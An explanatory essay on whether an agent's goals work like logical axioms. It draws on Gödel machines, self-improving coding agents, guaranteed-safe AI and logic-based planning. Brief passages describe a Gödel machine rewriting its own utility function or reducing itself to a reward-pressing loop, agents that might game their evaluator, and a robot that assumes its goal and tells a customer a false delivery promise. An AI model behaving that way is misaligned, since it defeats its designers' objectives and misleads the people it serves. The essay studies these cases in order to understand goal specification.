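# Whether an Artificial Agent's Goals Can Be Treated as Axioms of a Formal System

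## What it would mean for a goal to be an axiom

In artificial intelligence and philosophy, an agent is anything that acts to bring about some states of the world rather than others, such as a person, an animal, a chess program or a delivery robot. Its goals are the states it acts to bring about. Researchers who build or study artificial agents often want to write these goals down exactly, and one option is to write them as axioms, which in logic are the statements a reasoner starts from. Goals seem comparable to axioms because chains of reasons for acting also seem to stop somewhere. A robot drives to a depot to pick up a parcel, picks it up to deliver it, and delivers it because its designers built it to deliver parcels. Whether the comparison holds depends on what one takes an axiom to do, and people who call goals axioms do not all mean the same thing.

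### Axioms, theorems and models

A formal system consists of a language, a set of axioms and rules of inference. An axiom is a statement that any proof may use without justification. A theorem is a statement that can be derived from the axioms using the rules.

A small system will do as an example. Its language has names for things and one relation, "comes before". Its rules are those of ordinary logic, and it has two axioms:

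- Nothing comes before itself.
- If x comes before y, and y comes before z, then x comes before z.

One theorem is that no two things come before each other. If x came before y and y came before x, then by the axiom about chains x would come before itself, which the other axiom rules out.

The axioms do not specify what the things are. A model of a theory is a situation or structure in which all the theory's statements are true, and this theory has many. The whole numbers are a model if "comes before" means "is smaller than", and the members of a family are a model if it means "is an ancestor of". The family is not a model if "comes before" means "is a parent of", because a person's grandparent is not their parent.

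A system is consistent if one cannot prove both a statement and its negation in it. Any system that has a model is consistent, since no situation makes a statement both true and false. An inconsistent system of ordinary logic proves every statement, so its theorems carry no information. Given both P and not-P, a reasoner can infer "P or R" from P, where R is any statement, and then use not-P to rule out P and conclude R.

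A statement is independent of the axioms if they prove neither it nor its negation. "Of any two different things, one comes before the other" is true of the numbers and false of two sisters, neither of whom is the other's ancestor. Both structures are models, so the axioms cannot decide the question, and a mathematician may add either the statement or its negation and still have a consistent system. Independence is a large part of what makes goals look like axioms. On a common view, two agents could agree on every fact and still pursue opposite things, because the facts alone do not settle what to pursue. (Some philosophers deny this and hold that goals follow from beliefs.)

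### Goals, beliefs and the shopping list

Some goals follow from others. An agent holds a final goal, also called a terminal goal, for its own sake. It holds an instrumental goal only because it expects that goal to serve another. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, separated the two with a toy decision rule. An agent whose sister has pneumonia assigns a value of 1 to her living and 0 to her dying. It believes that she will live with probability 0.9 if it gives her penicillin and 0.3 if it does not. The expected value of giving the drug is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, against 0.3 for withholding it, so the agent gives her the drug. Her survival is the final goal because the agent values it directly, whereas penicillin has no value of its own in the calculation. If the agent came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, it would drop the instrumental goal of giving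 her the drug, but the values it assigns to the two outcomes would not change.

So an instrumental goal is a bit like a theorem that the agent derives from its final goals together with its beliefs. The likeness is loose, because in ordinary logic a theorem survives any addition to the axioms, while new information can remove an instrumental goal. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, someone is about to drive to a supermarket for chocolate, but drops that goal when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. One could reply that the news removed a premise ("there is chocolate at the supermarket"). That seems right, but it means that some of the premises change with the evidence, which axioms within a system do not.

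Those premises are beliefs. A belief is a state that is meant to fit the world and should change when it does not. A goal is a state that the agent acts to make the world fit. This difference is called direction of fit, and the usual illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957; passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*). A man goes round a town buying what is on his shopping list, and a detective follows him and lists what he buys. Suppose both lists include "butter", but the man bought margarine. The detective's mistake is in his record, but the man's is in his shopping, and it would be absurd for him to correct it by crossing out "butter" and writing "margarine". In Michael Thompson's summary, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), the detective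 corrects the mismatch by changing his list, and the shopper by changing what is in the basket.

Anscombe herself was making a slightly different point. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, her passage concerns two ways of knowing what happens, by recording it and by doing it, and contains nothing about beliefs and desires. The now standard reading in terms of mental states became attached to her only after work by John Searle in 1975. Also, not every state fits neatly into one category. The philosopher Ruth Millikan gave the example of the honeybee's dance, which both reports where the nectar is and sends other bees there. Still, the standard reading captures something real about the two lists, and it poses a problem for treating a goal as an axiom.

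The word "butter" is the same on both lists, and nothing in it shows whether it records a purchase or is an instruction to make one. Similarly, the sentence "The parcel is delivered by noon" in a formal system could be a forecast or a goal. Making it an axiom doesn't settle which, because an axiom, as logicians ordinarily use the term, is just a sentence that proofs may start from.

Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, quotes an example from Donald Davidson in which a cook wants to improve the taste of a stew and believes that adding sage will improve it. If we write the cook's reasoning as a proof, the belief supplies the premise that adding sage will improve the taste, and the desire supplies the premise that the cook improves the taste. Davidson observed that nothing interesting follows from these two premises, and certainly nothing in favour of adding sage. He therefore changed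 the second premise to something like "it is desirable to improve the taste of the stew", from which, together with the belief, one can conclude that adding sage is desirable.

Velleman doubts that a desire could consist in accepting a sentence of that kind, because young children want things long before they have a concept of something's being worth wanting. Davidson mostly avoided claiming that it does, and called the evaluative sentence the natural expression of the desire. For Velleman, desire and belief are different attitudes toward p. To want p is to regard p as something to be made true, while to believe p is to regard p as true, and neither amounts to accepting a longer sentence about p. If believing p consisted in judging that p is true, that judgment would consist in judging that "p is true" is true, and so on without end.

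If Velleman is right, a sentence's meaning alone can't make it a goal, so something outside the sentence has to mark it as one. This doesn't rule out the comparison with axioms, because a designer can store facts and goals in separate files in a robot's memory and write a program that handles them differently. But then much of what makes a sentence a goal is in the program, and calling the sentence an axiom doesn't specify what the program does with it.

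### Four senses of "axiom"

Take a courier robot with two goals:

- D: the parcel is delivered by noon.
- Q: the robot does not drive past the school.

Someone who says that the robot treats D or Q as an axiom could mean any of four things:

- The goal is *underived*: the robot does not get it from anything else that it holds.
- The goal is a *premise*: the robot uses it in proofs, alongside the facts.
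- The goal is a *condition*: the robot accepts only those solutions in which the goal holds.
- The goal is *fixed*: the robot never revises it.

Premises and conditions are easy to confuse because the same sentence can serve as either. Suppose that Mill Street runs past the school. If Q is a premise, the robot can prove from Q and the map that it will not drive down Mill Street. It can then use this result to prove that it will not meet the roadworks there, without examining any of its plans. If Q is a condition, the robot uses the map to work out where each candidate route goes and rejects those that pass the school. Computer scientists call such a condition an integrity constraint, meaning a statement that must hold in every acceptable solution but that no proof uses as a fact. Some agent designs do reason from goals as premises, and whether they can do so without reaching false conclusions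 depends on the design.

The two earlier axioms about "comes before" also worked more like conditions than premises. They picked out the structures that count as orderings. Parenthood failed to satisfy them, so it did not count as an ordering, but neither the axioms nor the family needed correcting. A goal that serves as a condition picks out the plans that qualify in much the same way. Direction of fit becomes relevant afterwards, when the robot carries out one of those plans.

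A goal can be an axiom in one of these senses but not in another. The robot may hold Q only because driving past the school endangers children, which makes Q derived, even though its planner enforces Q as a strict condition. The robot may not derive D from anything else, yet D is not fixed if the robot drops it whenever the customer cancels the order. A goal can also be fixed without ever appearing in a proof, as in a robot that scores outcomes with a formula on a chip it cannot rewrite and that has no theorem-prover.

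Mathematics gives the least support to what is perhaps the most natural everyday sense of "axiom", something one never gives up. Axioms are fixed within a given system, but only because changing them makes a different system, and mathematicians change systems when they have reason to. Euclid's parallel postulate, in its usual modern form, allows exactly one parallel to a given line through a given point off that line. Nineteenth-century geometers replaced it with rival postulates and got geometries that are consistent if Euclid's is. Mathematicians had less choice after 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege that Frege's axioms for logic led to a contradiction. The axioms allowed one to form the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, and that set is a member of itself exactly if it is not. In 1908 Ernst Zermelo published more restrictive axioms for sets, and descendants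 of these are now standard. Calling a robot's goal an axiom therefore does not keep it from changing, and a designer who wants it never to change has to protect it some other way.

### "Value axioms" on LessWrong

In June 2014, commenters on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, argued over how closely goals resemble axioms. One had named the experience of eating good barbecue as one of his final goals, and a sceptic asked whom he would kill if they stood in his way. Several people answered that a "terminal", or final, goal is one that is not instrumental, and that the term has nothing to do with importance. An agent's utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent prefers actions with a higher expected number. If that function is U = A + B, then A and B are both final goals, and the agent need not destroy all of B to get a little more A. Another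 commenter called final values axioms because a person cannot explain them by any of their other values. Someone else compared them to the parallel postulate, which a geometer can state and examine but cannot justify from Euclid's other axioms.

The sceptic found this a strange sort of axiom, since one could apparently ignore its implications whenever they did not suit. The commenter replied that these were "value axioms". On this account, final values are the roots of a graph of values, just as logical axioms are the roots of a graph of theorems. But final values are used to derive how good a choice is, rather than whether a statement holds, so they can conflict without contradiction. Asked what that meant, the commenter explained that conflicting logical axioms produce a contradiction that breaks the whole system, whereas conflicting values do not do this in value systems that judge choices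 by their consequences.

These are forum comments of a few sentences each, with no authority beyond their arguments, but the distinction is a good one. It arises because A and B in the formula are terms in a sum, and terms are neither true nor false, so they cannot contradict each other. The commenter's comparison is therefore right in that goals, like axioms, are underived, but it fails in that goals are not premises, because only statements can be premises.

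The sceptic had two further complaints. The first was that an agent can have several final goals only if they never conflict. The formula seems to answer this, at least for an agent whose goals have weights. The second was that nobody had given any evidence that people have final goals, and this complaint still stands. Describing final goals as the roots of a graph assumes that chains of reasons end, but they might run in a circle instead. For example, someone may value health because it lets them work, and work because it keeps them healthy. For an artificial agent whose designers wrote its goals down, we can at least identify the roots.

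### The courier learns something

The courier's goals are statements, unlike A and B, so they can take part in a contradiction. On the morning of the delivery the robot learns a fact:

- F: the only open route runs past the school.

Let F include the background fact that the robot can deliver the parcel only by driving along an open route. Then F implies that D and Q cannot both hold, or in symbols, F → ¬(D ∧ Q).

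D and Q do not contradict each other. They have a model in which another street is open and the robot delivers the parcel by noon without going near the school. D and F have a model in which the robot drives past the school and arrives at twenty to twelve. Q and F have one in which the robot stays where it is. But the three together have no model, and because F is a correct belief, the robot cannot remove the contradiction by giving up F.

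## The view that goals are axioms an agent reasons from

If the courier robot used D and Q as premises alongside its correct belief F, it could prove any statement, including that it should drive into the river. One way to avoid this is to have the axioms assign values to events instead. For example, delivering the parcel by noon could add 10 to the robot's score, and driving past the school could subtract 50. These axioms are consistent with F, because neither implies that the parcel arrives or that the robot avoids the school. The robot can still use them with F to infer that delivering scores −40 and staying put scores 0, so it stays put.

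The most literal design of this kind is the Gödel machine, a computer that rewrites its own program whenever it can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003, revised until 2006) specifies the design, which remains theoretical, in enough detail to show where the goal is encoded.

### Six kinds of axiom

The machine's storage is one long string of bits, which holds its clock, its inputs and outputs, and its program. The program starts with two parts. A problem solver deals with the outside world, perhaps rather badly, while a proof searcher looks for something better. The proof searcher works in a formal system with six kinds of axiom:

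- *Hardware axioms* describe how the storage changes from one time step to the next. One of them might state that the pointer to the current instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps elsewhere.
- *Reward axioms* give the costs of computing and acting, and the value of certain inputs, such as the signal a robot receives when it bumps into an obstacle.
- *Environment axioms* restrict how the world can respond to the machine's outputs. They can be very weak, for instance that the responses follow some unknown but computable probability distribution.
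- *Uncertainty axioms* are the usual axioms of arithmetic, probability theory and the like, which the machine needs for reasoning about things it cannot predict exactly.
- *Initial state axioms* list what the storage contains at the first step, including the machine's own program.
- *Utility axioms* define the overall goal as a utility function u, for example the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life.

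Schmidhuber's sample reward axiom concerns two bits of storage that only outside inputs can change. Let R(t₁, t₂) be the total reward between steps t₁ and t₂. The axiom states that if the two bits read "11" at step t₂, then R(t₁, t₂) = R(t₁, t₂ − 1) + 3. So if the total is 20 and the next two inputs are both "11", it rises to 23 and then to 26. The designer chooses what sets the bits to "11", for example a customer pressing a button when a parcel arrives.

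This is a strong case for calling goals axioms. Nothing else in the system implies that a "11" is worth 3, and proofs use that value as a premise, just as they use facts about the hardware. A designer can also give the machine a different goal by changing the axioms about reward and utility and leaving the rest of the design the same. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine looks for a short round trip through a network, and its only reward is 1 divided by the length of the shortest trip it has found when time runs out. In another, it has to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the reward is 1 divided by the time it takes.

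### From a proof to a rewrite

The proof searcher runs many small programs called proof techniques and gives more running time to those with higher initial probabilities. A proof technique builds a proof line by line, using a short list of instructions. One instruction copies an axiom into the proof, and another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines. A third reads part of the storage and adds the result as a theorem with a time stamp, such as "at step 7,775,555, bits 6 to 9 read 1001".

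The time stamp matters for the comparison between beliefs and axioms because it lets a Gödel machine keep an observation when things change. It remains true that the bits read 1001 at that step. The shopper who heard about the earthquake, by contrast, had to give up the premise that there was chocolate at the supermarket.

A proof technique can also write a candidate for a new program. What the searcher wants is a proof of the *target theorem* for that candidate:

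u(state at t₁ with the switch on) > u(state at t₁ with the switch off)

The switch is a single bit. If it is on, the machine runs the candidate. If it is off, the machine carries on with its current program, which includes the search for other candidates. The time t₁ lies slightly in the future, because checking a proof and throwing the switch take time. A routine called "check" then does the following:

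1. It tests whether the last line of the proof has the form of the target theorem.
2. It tests whether enough time remains to throw the switch before t₁. If either test fails, the search continues.
3. It turns the switch on and waits until t₁ has passed.
4. It hands control to the candidate, which may overwrite all the software, including the proof searcher and the axioms.

Nothing else in the machine can turn the switch on or start a candidate.

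Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem states that, for any utility function that can be formalized, and assuming the axioms are consistent, running a candidate program that passes the Gödel machine's check has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. Under these conditions, the machine does not accept a small improvement when waiting for a larger one would have higher utility.

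The proof depends on what "off" means. A machine that leaves the switch off keeps searching for proofs, so the utility of "off" includes any better rewrite it would find later. Suppose one candidate rewrite is worth 110, counting everything it would go on to do, and if the machine waited an hour, it would find another worth 150 even after the delay. Then "off" is worth 150. The target theorem for the first candidate would be 110 > 150, which is false, so the machine should not be able to prove it.

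The axioms are assumed to be consistent because a machine with inconsistent axioms could prove the target theorem for any candidate. But consistency seems too weak, since axioms can be consistent and still false of the actual machine and its surroundings. If an environment axiom wrongly stated that a certain output always brings a "11", the machine might prove that it should produce that output forever. So the guarantee applies to the world as the axioms describe it. Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms reduce the danger of contradiction, since a prediction with a probability below 1 can fail without contradicting anything. The machine also cannot adopt an improvement unless it can prove that it is one, and Gödel's theorems imply that it will be unable to prove some true statements.

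### Rewriting the utility function

A candidate may overwrite the axioms, so it could in principle replace u with a function that awards a million points for doing nothing. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can make this change only if it first proves that the change is useful according to its *present* utility function. The target theorem contains the old u, so the change is judged by how many "11"s the machine would receive afterward, not by the million points. A machine that no longer sought "11"s would probably receive fewer of them.

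In exceptional cases, a Gödel machine would replace its utility function. For example, if the operators reliably sent a stream of "11"s to any machine that adopted a new utility function, a Gödel machine that could prove this would adopt it. Its goal is an axiom in that it is underived and serves as a premise, but it is not fixed.

In another of Schmidhuber's cases, the machine gets the most reward by repeating one action forever, as fast as possible. It may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. The machine needed the axioms to choose this behaviour, but what remains could be a loop that presses a lever and keeps raising u without containing any axioms.

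### Reversing the inequality

The utility axioms define a quantity u, but they don't state that the machine should raise it. Suppose an engineer changes one symbol in the check routine so that it looks for a proof that u is *lower* with the switch on. The engineer must also update the initial state axioms that transcribe this routine, but those only describe code, and the definitions of reward and utility stay the same. The new machine rewrites itself whenever it can prove that doing so lowers u, and it avoids "11"s as thoroughly as the original seeks them. Similarly, golf and basketball both have rules for counting points, but a further rule determines whether the high or low score wins.

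The goal can't lie entirely in the rule that acts on proofs, because the machine that looks for short round trips and the one that works on Goldbach's conjecture use the same rule. A defender of the axiom view can say that the rule and the axioms work as a unit. Reversing the inequality has the same effect as keeping it and putting a minus sign in front of u, so "raise u" and "lower −u" are one goal written in two ways. The defender can add that nobody could derive a theorem from Euclid's axioms without rules of inference either, yet it is the axioms that make the geometry Euclidean.

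The defender seems right that they form a unit, but the comparison with geometry is imperfect because a rule of inference leads from statements to another statement, whereas the check routine leads from a statement to an act. Adding an axiom such as "the machine ought to raise u" would not remove this difference. The searcher could then prove that the machine ought to switch, but some routine would still have to act on such theorems, and an engineer could reverse that routine too. Lewis Carroll made a similar point about logic in 1895. In his dialogue, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but insists on having each rule of inference written down as another premise, so it never reaches the conclusion.

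In a Gödel machine, the axioms specify what the goal is about, and the check routine gives it the direction of fit that makes it a goal.

### Preference as a definition

In 2010 Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, proposed a more abstract design, in which a theory defines what the agent prefers. The theory could be standard set theory with added definitions of two constants: A, the action the agent takes, and U, the resulting utility. Nesov calls the axioms that define U the agent's *preference*. They need not mention A, and the agent must work out how U depends on A by searching for proofs of statements such as "if A = 1, then U = 10", which Nesov calls moral arguments. When time runs out, the agent performs the action for which it has proved the highest utility. LessWrong's entry on *ambient decision theory* describes this kind of agent as controlling which mathematical structure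 a fixed definition defines.

This control is unusual because the definitions already settle the values of A and U. The agent therefore must not learn its own action too early. Suppose that it has proved A = 2 and is still searching. Because a false statement implies anything, the agent can now also prove "if A = 1, then U = 100,000". If it has not proved that another action gives a utility at least as high, it performs action 1, which contradicts what it proved. A consistent agent therefore can't prove what it will do while it still has time to search.

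In Nesov's account, the agent's preference is part of a theory in the full sense, and the agent's proofs depend on it. But an agent that always chose the action with the *lowest* proved utility could have exactly the same preference axioms, because the possible actions are formulas that the agent recognizes and carries out from outside its theory. Nesov also notes that once the agent has proved its moral arguments, it can discard the preference, since the arguments already contain what it needs to choose.

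### Tests in place of proofs

For present-day AI systems, nobody can supply the proofs that a Gödel machine requires. As Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), even an extra tool for running tests may help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how the underlying language model was trained. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, relies on experiments instead. It keeps an archive of coding agents, starting with one. In each round it picks an agent, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The system scores the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. After 80 rounds the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7%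 on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

Zhang and colleagues also dropped the requirement that every change be an improvement. Their archive keeps agents that do worse than their parents, because such agents sometimes have better descendants. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. A Gödel machine's target theorem already covers such cases, because it counts whatever a rewrite leads to later. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places in the same line of work, tries to approximate this by rating an agent on the productivity of all its descendants.

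The system does not use proofs, so it does not need utility axioms. Its goal is in the code that scores and selects agents, and the agents cannot edit the selection process. The goal is therefore more fixed than a Gödel machine's, though it is less like a premise.

The system's successor, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), keeps this arrangement. Each agent can also edit the procedure by which it produces new agents, but the evaluator and the task data stay out of its reach, partly to keep agents from gaming the evaluation. On one task, predicting whether machine-learning conferences had accepted a paper, median test accuracy rose from 0 to 0.71, although the starting agent scored 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format. The researchers say that every system implemented so far has some fixed boundary, such as its objective. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*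 (2026) describes the same path from proofs to tests to editable improvement procedures.

Some researchers have kept a stricter test for accepting changes. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, accept a change only if separate evidence confirms it strongly enough to keep risk over the whole run within a limit. Theoretical work on the original design also continues. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a proof that a certain kind of introspective program is equivalent to a Gödel machine and inherits its guarantee.

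*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that, in the general case, no procedure that always reaches a verdict can both accept every available improvement and reject every other change. This applies to tests as well as proofs. The difficulty comes from candidate changes whose behaviour depends on the verdict itself. Allowing a small rate of error doesn't remove it, but exhaustive checking works if the designer limits the number of candidates and the length of each evaluation. The Gödel machine doesn't accept every improvement, since it ignores those it cannot prove.

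### A specification outside the agent

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, kept the formal statement and the proof but moved them out of the agent. In their proposal, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it fails. This guarantee does not depend on how the developers built the system or whether anyone can interpret it.

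The specification is therefore a condition the agent is checked against, rather than a premise for it. A courier that had passed verification for Q would not need to store Q or reason from it. The verifier does the reasoning, and the developers decide what to do with the result.

The guarantee again depends on a description of the world, and Dalrymple and colleagues show one way to allow for errors in it. If the description is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, the bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

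Writing the specification is hard too. Engineers routinely specify that a robot must avoid collisions, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a definition of harm and a very detailed model of what people do with advice. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, so that it is under no pressure to keep optimizing for it. The courier could satisfy Q completely by never leaving the depot. A Gödel machine's utility function does not have to meet this requirement. For example, a machine that earns 3 for each "11" can always gain by getting one more.

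## The view that goals are statements to be proved or made true

Suppose an engineer adds D, "the parcel is delivered by noon", to the courier robot's list of facts, and the robot plans by looking for a proof that the parcel will arrive. Because D is now an axiom, the proof is just D, and it doesn't require the robot to drive anywhere. The robot therefore stays at the depot, and if the customer calls, it tells them that the parcel will be there by noon.

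The robot has wrongly taken for granted the outcome it should bring about. A Gödel machine avoids this mistake because its axioms assign values to deliveries without implying that any will happen. An engineer can also avoid it by keeping D as a plain statement, with the same logical form as a belief, and changing how the robot uses it.

### Proving that the goal can be reached

One option is to make the goal the theorem. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, described a program called QA3 that finds plans in this way. Its axioms are about *states*, which are situations at a moment, and they treat an action as a function that turns one state into another. The general scheme is:

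facts + action axioms ⊢ there is a state s in which the goal holds

The symbol ⊢ means that the statement on the right can be proved from those on the left. In Green's first example, a robot can push an object between positions b, c and d. Let push(b, c, s) be the state that results from pushing the object from b to c in state s. The axioms are:

- In the starting state s₁, the object is at b.
- For any s, if the object is at b in s, it is at c in push(b, c, s).
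- For any s, if the object is at c in s, it is at d in push(c, d, s).

The goal is to have the object at d, so QA3 tries to prove that there is a state in which it is there. It does this by contradiction, starting from the assumption that the object is never at d. It also attaches a note to this assumption, which Green calls the answer literal, to keep track of the state it is looking for:

1. Either the object is not at d in s, or s is an answer.
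2. By the axiom about pushing from c to d, either the object is not at c in s, or push(c, d, s) is an answer.
3. By the axiom about pushing from b to c, either the object is not at b in s, or push(c, d, push(b, c, s)) is an answer.
4. The object is at b in s₁, so push(c, d, push(b, c, s₁)) is an answer.

Read from the inside out, the answer is a plan: push the object from b to c, then from c to d.

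QA3 assumes the negation of the goal in order to refute it, and the goal itself is not among the axioms. If the engineer added an axiom that there is a state in which the object is at d, the prover would give this state a name, say k, and k would immediately be an answer. This is the one-line proof again, and it is useless because k contains no actions.

Even when the axioms are fine, a proof that the goal is reachable may not provide a plan the agent can follow. Green gives the example of an automaton that starts at a and whose goal is to reach d. Action i takes it to either b or c, but the axioms don't specify which. Action j leads from b to d, and action k leads from c to d. QA3 can prove that d is reachable, but its answer is "i then j, or i then k", which leaves open whether the automaton should do j or k after i. Green's remedy is to add axioms about tests, so that the prover can construct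 the plan "do i, then do j if you are at b and k otherwise", and to make the prover reject either-or answers.

The theorem also has to include everything that makes a plan usable. In lecture slides, Brachman and Levesque (2005) ask for a state that satisfies the goal and is also *legal*, meaning that the agent can execute each action at its point in the plan. In their example, an object is on a table and the goal is to have it on the floor. An axiom states that dropping an object puts it on the floor. Without the legality requirement, the prover could answer "drop it", even though nobody has picked the object up.

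### Finding a situation in which the goal is true

Green's method did not scale up to problems of realistic size. Many researchers concluded that planning needs specialised algorithms, but Kautz and Selman (1996) thought that the trouble was only with this kind of theorem-proving. In 1992 they had proposed *planning as satisfiability*, in which the goal does go on the list with everything else:

find a model of: facts about the start + action axioms + goal

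Each statement on the list concerns a particular time step, for example "block A is on block B at step 3" or "the robot picks up A at step 3". A model here assigns true or false to each of these simple statements so that everything on the list is true. The plan consists of the actions that are true in the model. The engineer has to fix the number of steps in advance but can try several numbers. If the shortest plan takes 7 steps, a search might try 2, 4 and 8, then 6, and finally 7.

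Kautz and Selman gave all of this to general-purpose solvers without marking which statements were goals. The method still avoids the courier's mistake, because the engineer doesn't use the solver to find out whether the parcel arrives, which is true in every model. The engineer uses it to find out what else is true in the model, in particular what the robot does at each step.

This only works if the axioms rule out models in which the goal comes true for no reason. Take a courier problem with two times, 0 and 1, and a single action, "deliver":

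- *Start:* at time 0, the parcel is at the depot and not at the customer's.
- *Action:* if the robot delivers at time 0, then at time 1 the parcel is at the customer's and not at the depot.
- *Goal:* at time 1, the parcel is at the customer's.

In the model the engineer has in mind, the robot delivers. But there is another in which the robot does nothing and the parcel is at the customer's at time 1 anyway. The action axiom is true in this model, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So the parcel has arrived by itself, and the solver may return an empty plan. (There is even a model in which the parcel is in both places at time 1.)

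The list lacks an axiom about how things change. Kautz, McAllester and Selman, in *Encoding Plans in Propositional Logic*, use *explanatory frame axioms*, which state that if a fact changes, one of the actions that can change it must have occurred. For the courier, if the parcel is not at the customer's at time 0 but is there at time 1, the robot must have delivered it at time 0. With this axiom added, the robot delivers the parcel in every model.

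Kautz and Selman's original method used four conditions instead:

- An action implies its preconditions and its effects.
- Exactly one action occurs at each step.
- The description of the start is complete.
- If an action does not affect a fact, the fact stays as it was.

If the description of the start leaves out where the parcel is, the solver can put it at the customer's from the beginning. The condition about unaffected facts applies only when an action occurs, so if a step could pass without any action, the parcel could move during that step. There must therefore be exactly one action at each step, with doing nothing counted as an action.

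Kautz and colleagues remark that unintended models are harmless for deduction. A proved statement must be true in every model of the axioms, so an extra model can block a proof but can't create one. A theorem-prover with too few axioms about change will miss plans that would have worked, while a satisfiability solver with the same gap will return plans that don't work. The second kind of error seems worse for a robot, though an empty plan is easy to spot.

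The method was fast. One of Kautz and Selman's solvers, Walksat, makes random changes to a trial assignment until everything on the list is true. On one problem about stacking blocks, it took 22 seconds, while Graphplan, one of the best specialised planners of the time, took over seven hours. The method also makes it easy to express conditions on what happens along the way. The engineer would assert D for noon and, for every step, "the robot is not driving past the school", which is what Q requires.

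### Goals as constraints on an agent's beliefs

Planning as satisfiability puts goals and facts in one set of sentences. Kowalski and Sadri (1996), in *Towards a unified agent architecture that combines rationality with reactivity*, keep them apart, following database designers, who distinguish sentences that define the data from integrity constraints that the data must satisfy. Suppose a courier firm's database contains the sentence "every parcel has a recipient", and a clerk enters a parcel without one. If the sentence were part of the data, one could infer that the parcel has some recipient. If it were a constraint, the entry would violate it, and the clerk would have to correct the entry.

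In Kowalski and Sadri's design, the agent's beliefs are a logic program, which is a set of sentences of the form "conclusion if conditions". Its goals are integrity constraints. The beliefs leave open what the agent will do, so it can look for actions to add to them:

beliefs + actions ⊨ goals

The symbol ⊨ means that the goals are true in all the intended models of the beliefs together with the actions. Logicians call a search for suitable assumptions *abduction*. A doctor uses abduction when she looks for a disease that would explain a rash, and the agent uses it to find actions that would achieve its goals. Since the goals, D, are on the right of the ⊨, the agent can't assume them in order to establish them.

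Goals of this kind can be rules as well as single outcomes. Kowalski and Sadri give the example of a guard whose top-level goal is to maintain security, which its beliefs define as raising the alarm whenever there is an intruder. The agent can replace the goal with its definition to get the rule "if there is an intruder, raise the alarm". An engineer could also make this replacement in advance and install only the rule. The guard would then behave the same way without containing any statement about security, so it can serve a goal that only its designer has written down. Kowalski and Sadri add that an agent might learn such a rule directly from experience, so nobody need have derived it from a higher goal.

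### The fox and the crow

Kowalski (2010), in *Computational Logic and Human Thinking*, shows how this works with Aesop's fable in which a fox flatters a crow into dropping its cheese. The fox has one *maintenance goal*, which is a goal of keeping up some relationship with a changing world:

- If I become hungry, then I have food and I eat it.

She also has some beliefs:

- An animal has an object if it is near the object and picks it up.
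- I am near the cheese if the crow has it and sings.
- The crow sings if I praise it.
- Cheese is food, and food is an object.

Kowalski lets the fox take one step of reasoning at a time, between observing and acting:

1. The fox observes that she is hungry. This matches the condition of her maintenance goal, so she reasons forwards to an *achievement goal*, which is a goal of reaching some future state: she has food and eats it.
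2. She reasons backwards from having food to what would bring it about, which is being near some food and picking it up.
3. She observes that the crow has cheese. Reasoning forwards from this, she forms a new belief, that she will be near the cheese if the crow sings.
4. She uses this belief backwards. Her goals are now that the crow sings, that she picks up the cheese and that she eats it.
5. She reasons backwards once more, from the crow's singing to praising the crow. This is something she can simply do, so she does it.

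In the remaining steps, she picks up the cheese on her second attempt and eats it. Her achievement goal is gone, but her maintenance goal remains for the next time she is hungry.

The maintenance goal and the beliefs are all conditionals. The fox reasons forwards from her hunger in the same way as from her observation of the crow, but she uses the results differently. If she stored the maintenance goal as a belief, then when she became hungry she would infer that she has food and eats it, and would see no need to do anything. This is the courier's mistake in another form. According to Kowalski, goals and beliefs are true or false of the world in the same sense, but the agent can try to make its goals true by acting. The fox avoids the mistake by keeping the two kinds of sentence apart and labelling whatever she derives from a goal as a goal too.

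The design also has a gap in how the fox monitors her actions. She checks whether each action succeeded, but not whether it achieved the goal behind it. If she praises the crow and it only bows, she will still try to pick up the cheese, which is in the tree. *A Logical Framework for Combining Goal-reduction, Condition-action Rules and More*, another version of Kowalski's chapter, notes that this check would be unnecessary if the fox's beliefs were sure to be true.

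### A fox that is never hungry

According to a footnote in the same version of the chapter, the fox could also satisfy her goal by trying to prevent herself from becoming hungry. "If I become hungry, then I have food and I eat it" is false only if she becomes hungry and doesn't then eat, so it is true if she never becomes hungry. She could sensibly prevent hunger by eating early. But if she died in her sleep, she would never become hungry again either, and the implication could no longer become false.

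According to the main text, an agent needn't make the conditions of its maintenance goals true, since that would only create work. This explains why the fox doesn't make herself hungry in order to eat, but not why she shouldn't prevent hunger, which might save her work. She doesn't prevent it because she uses the rule only to reason forwards to its conclusion once an observation matches its condition, and never looks for ways to make the condition false.

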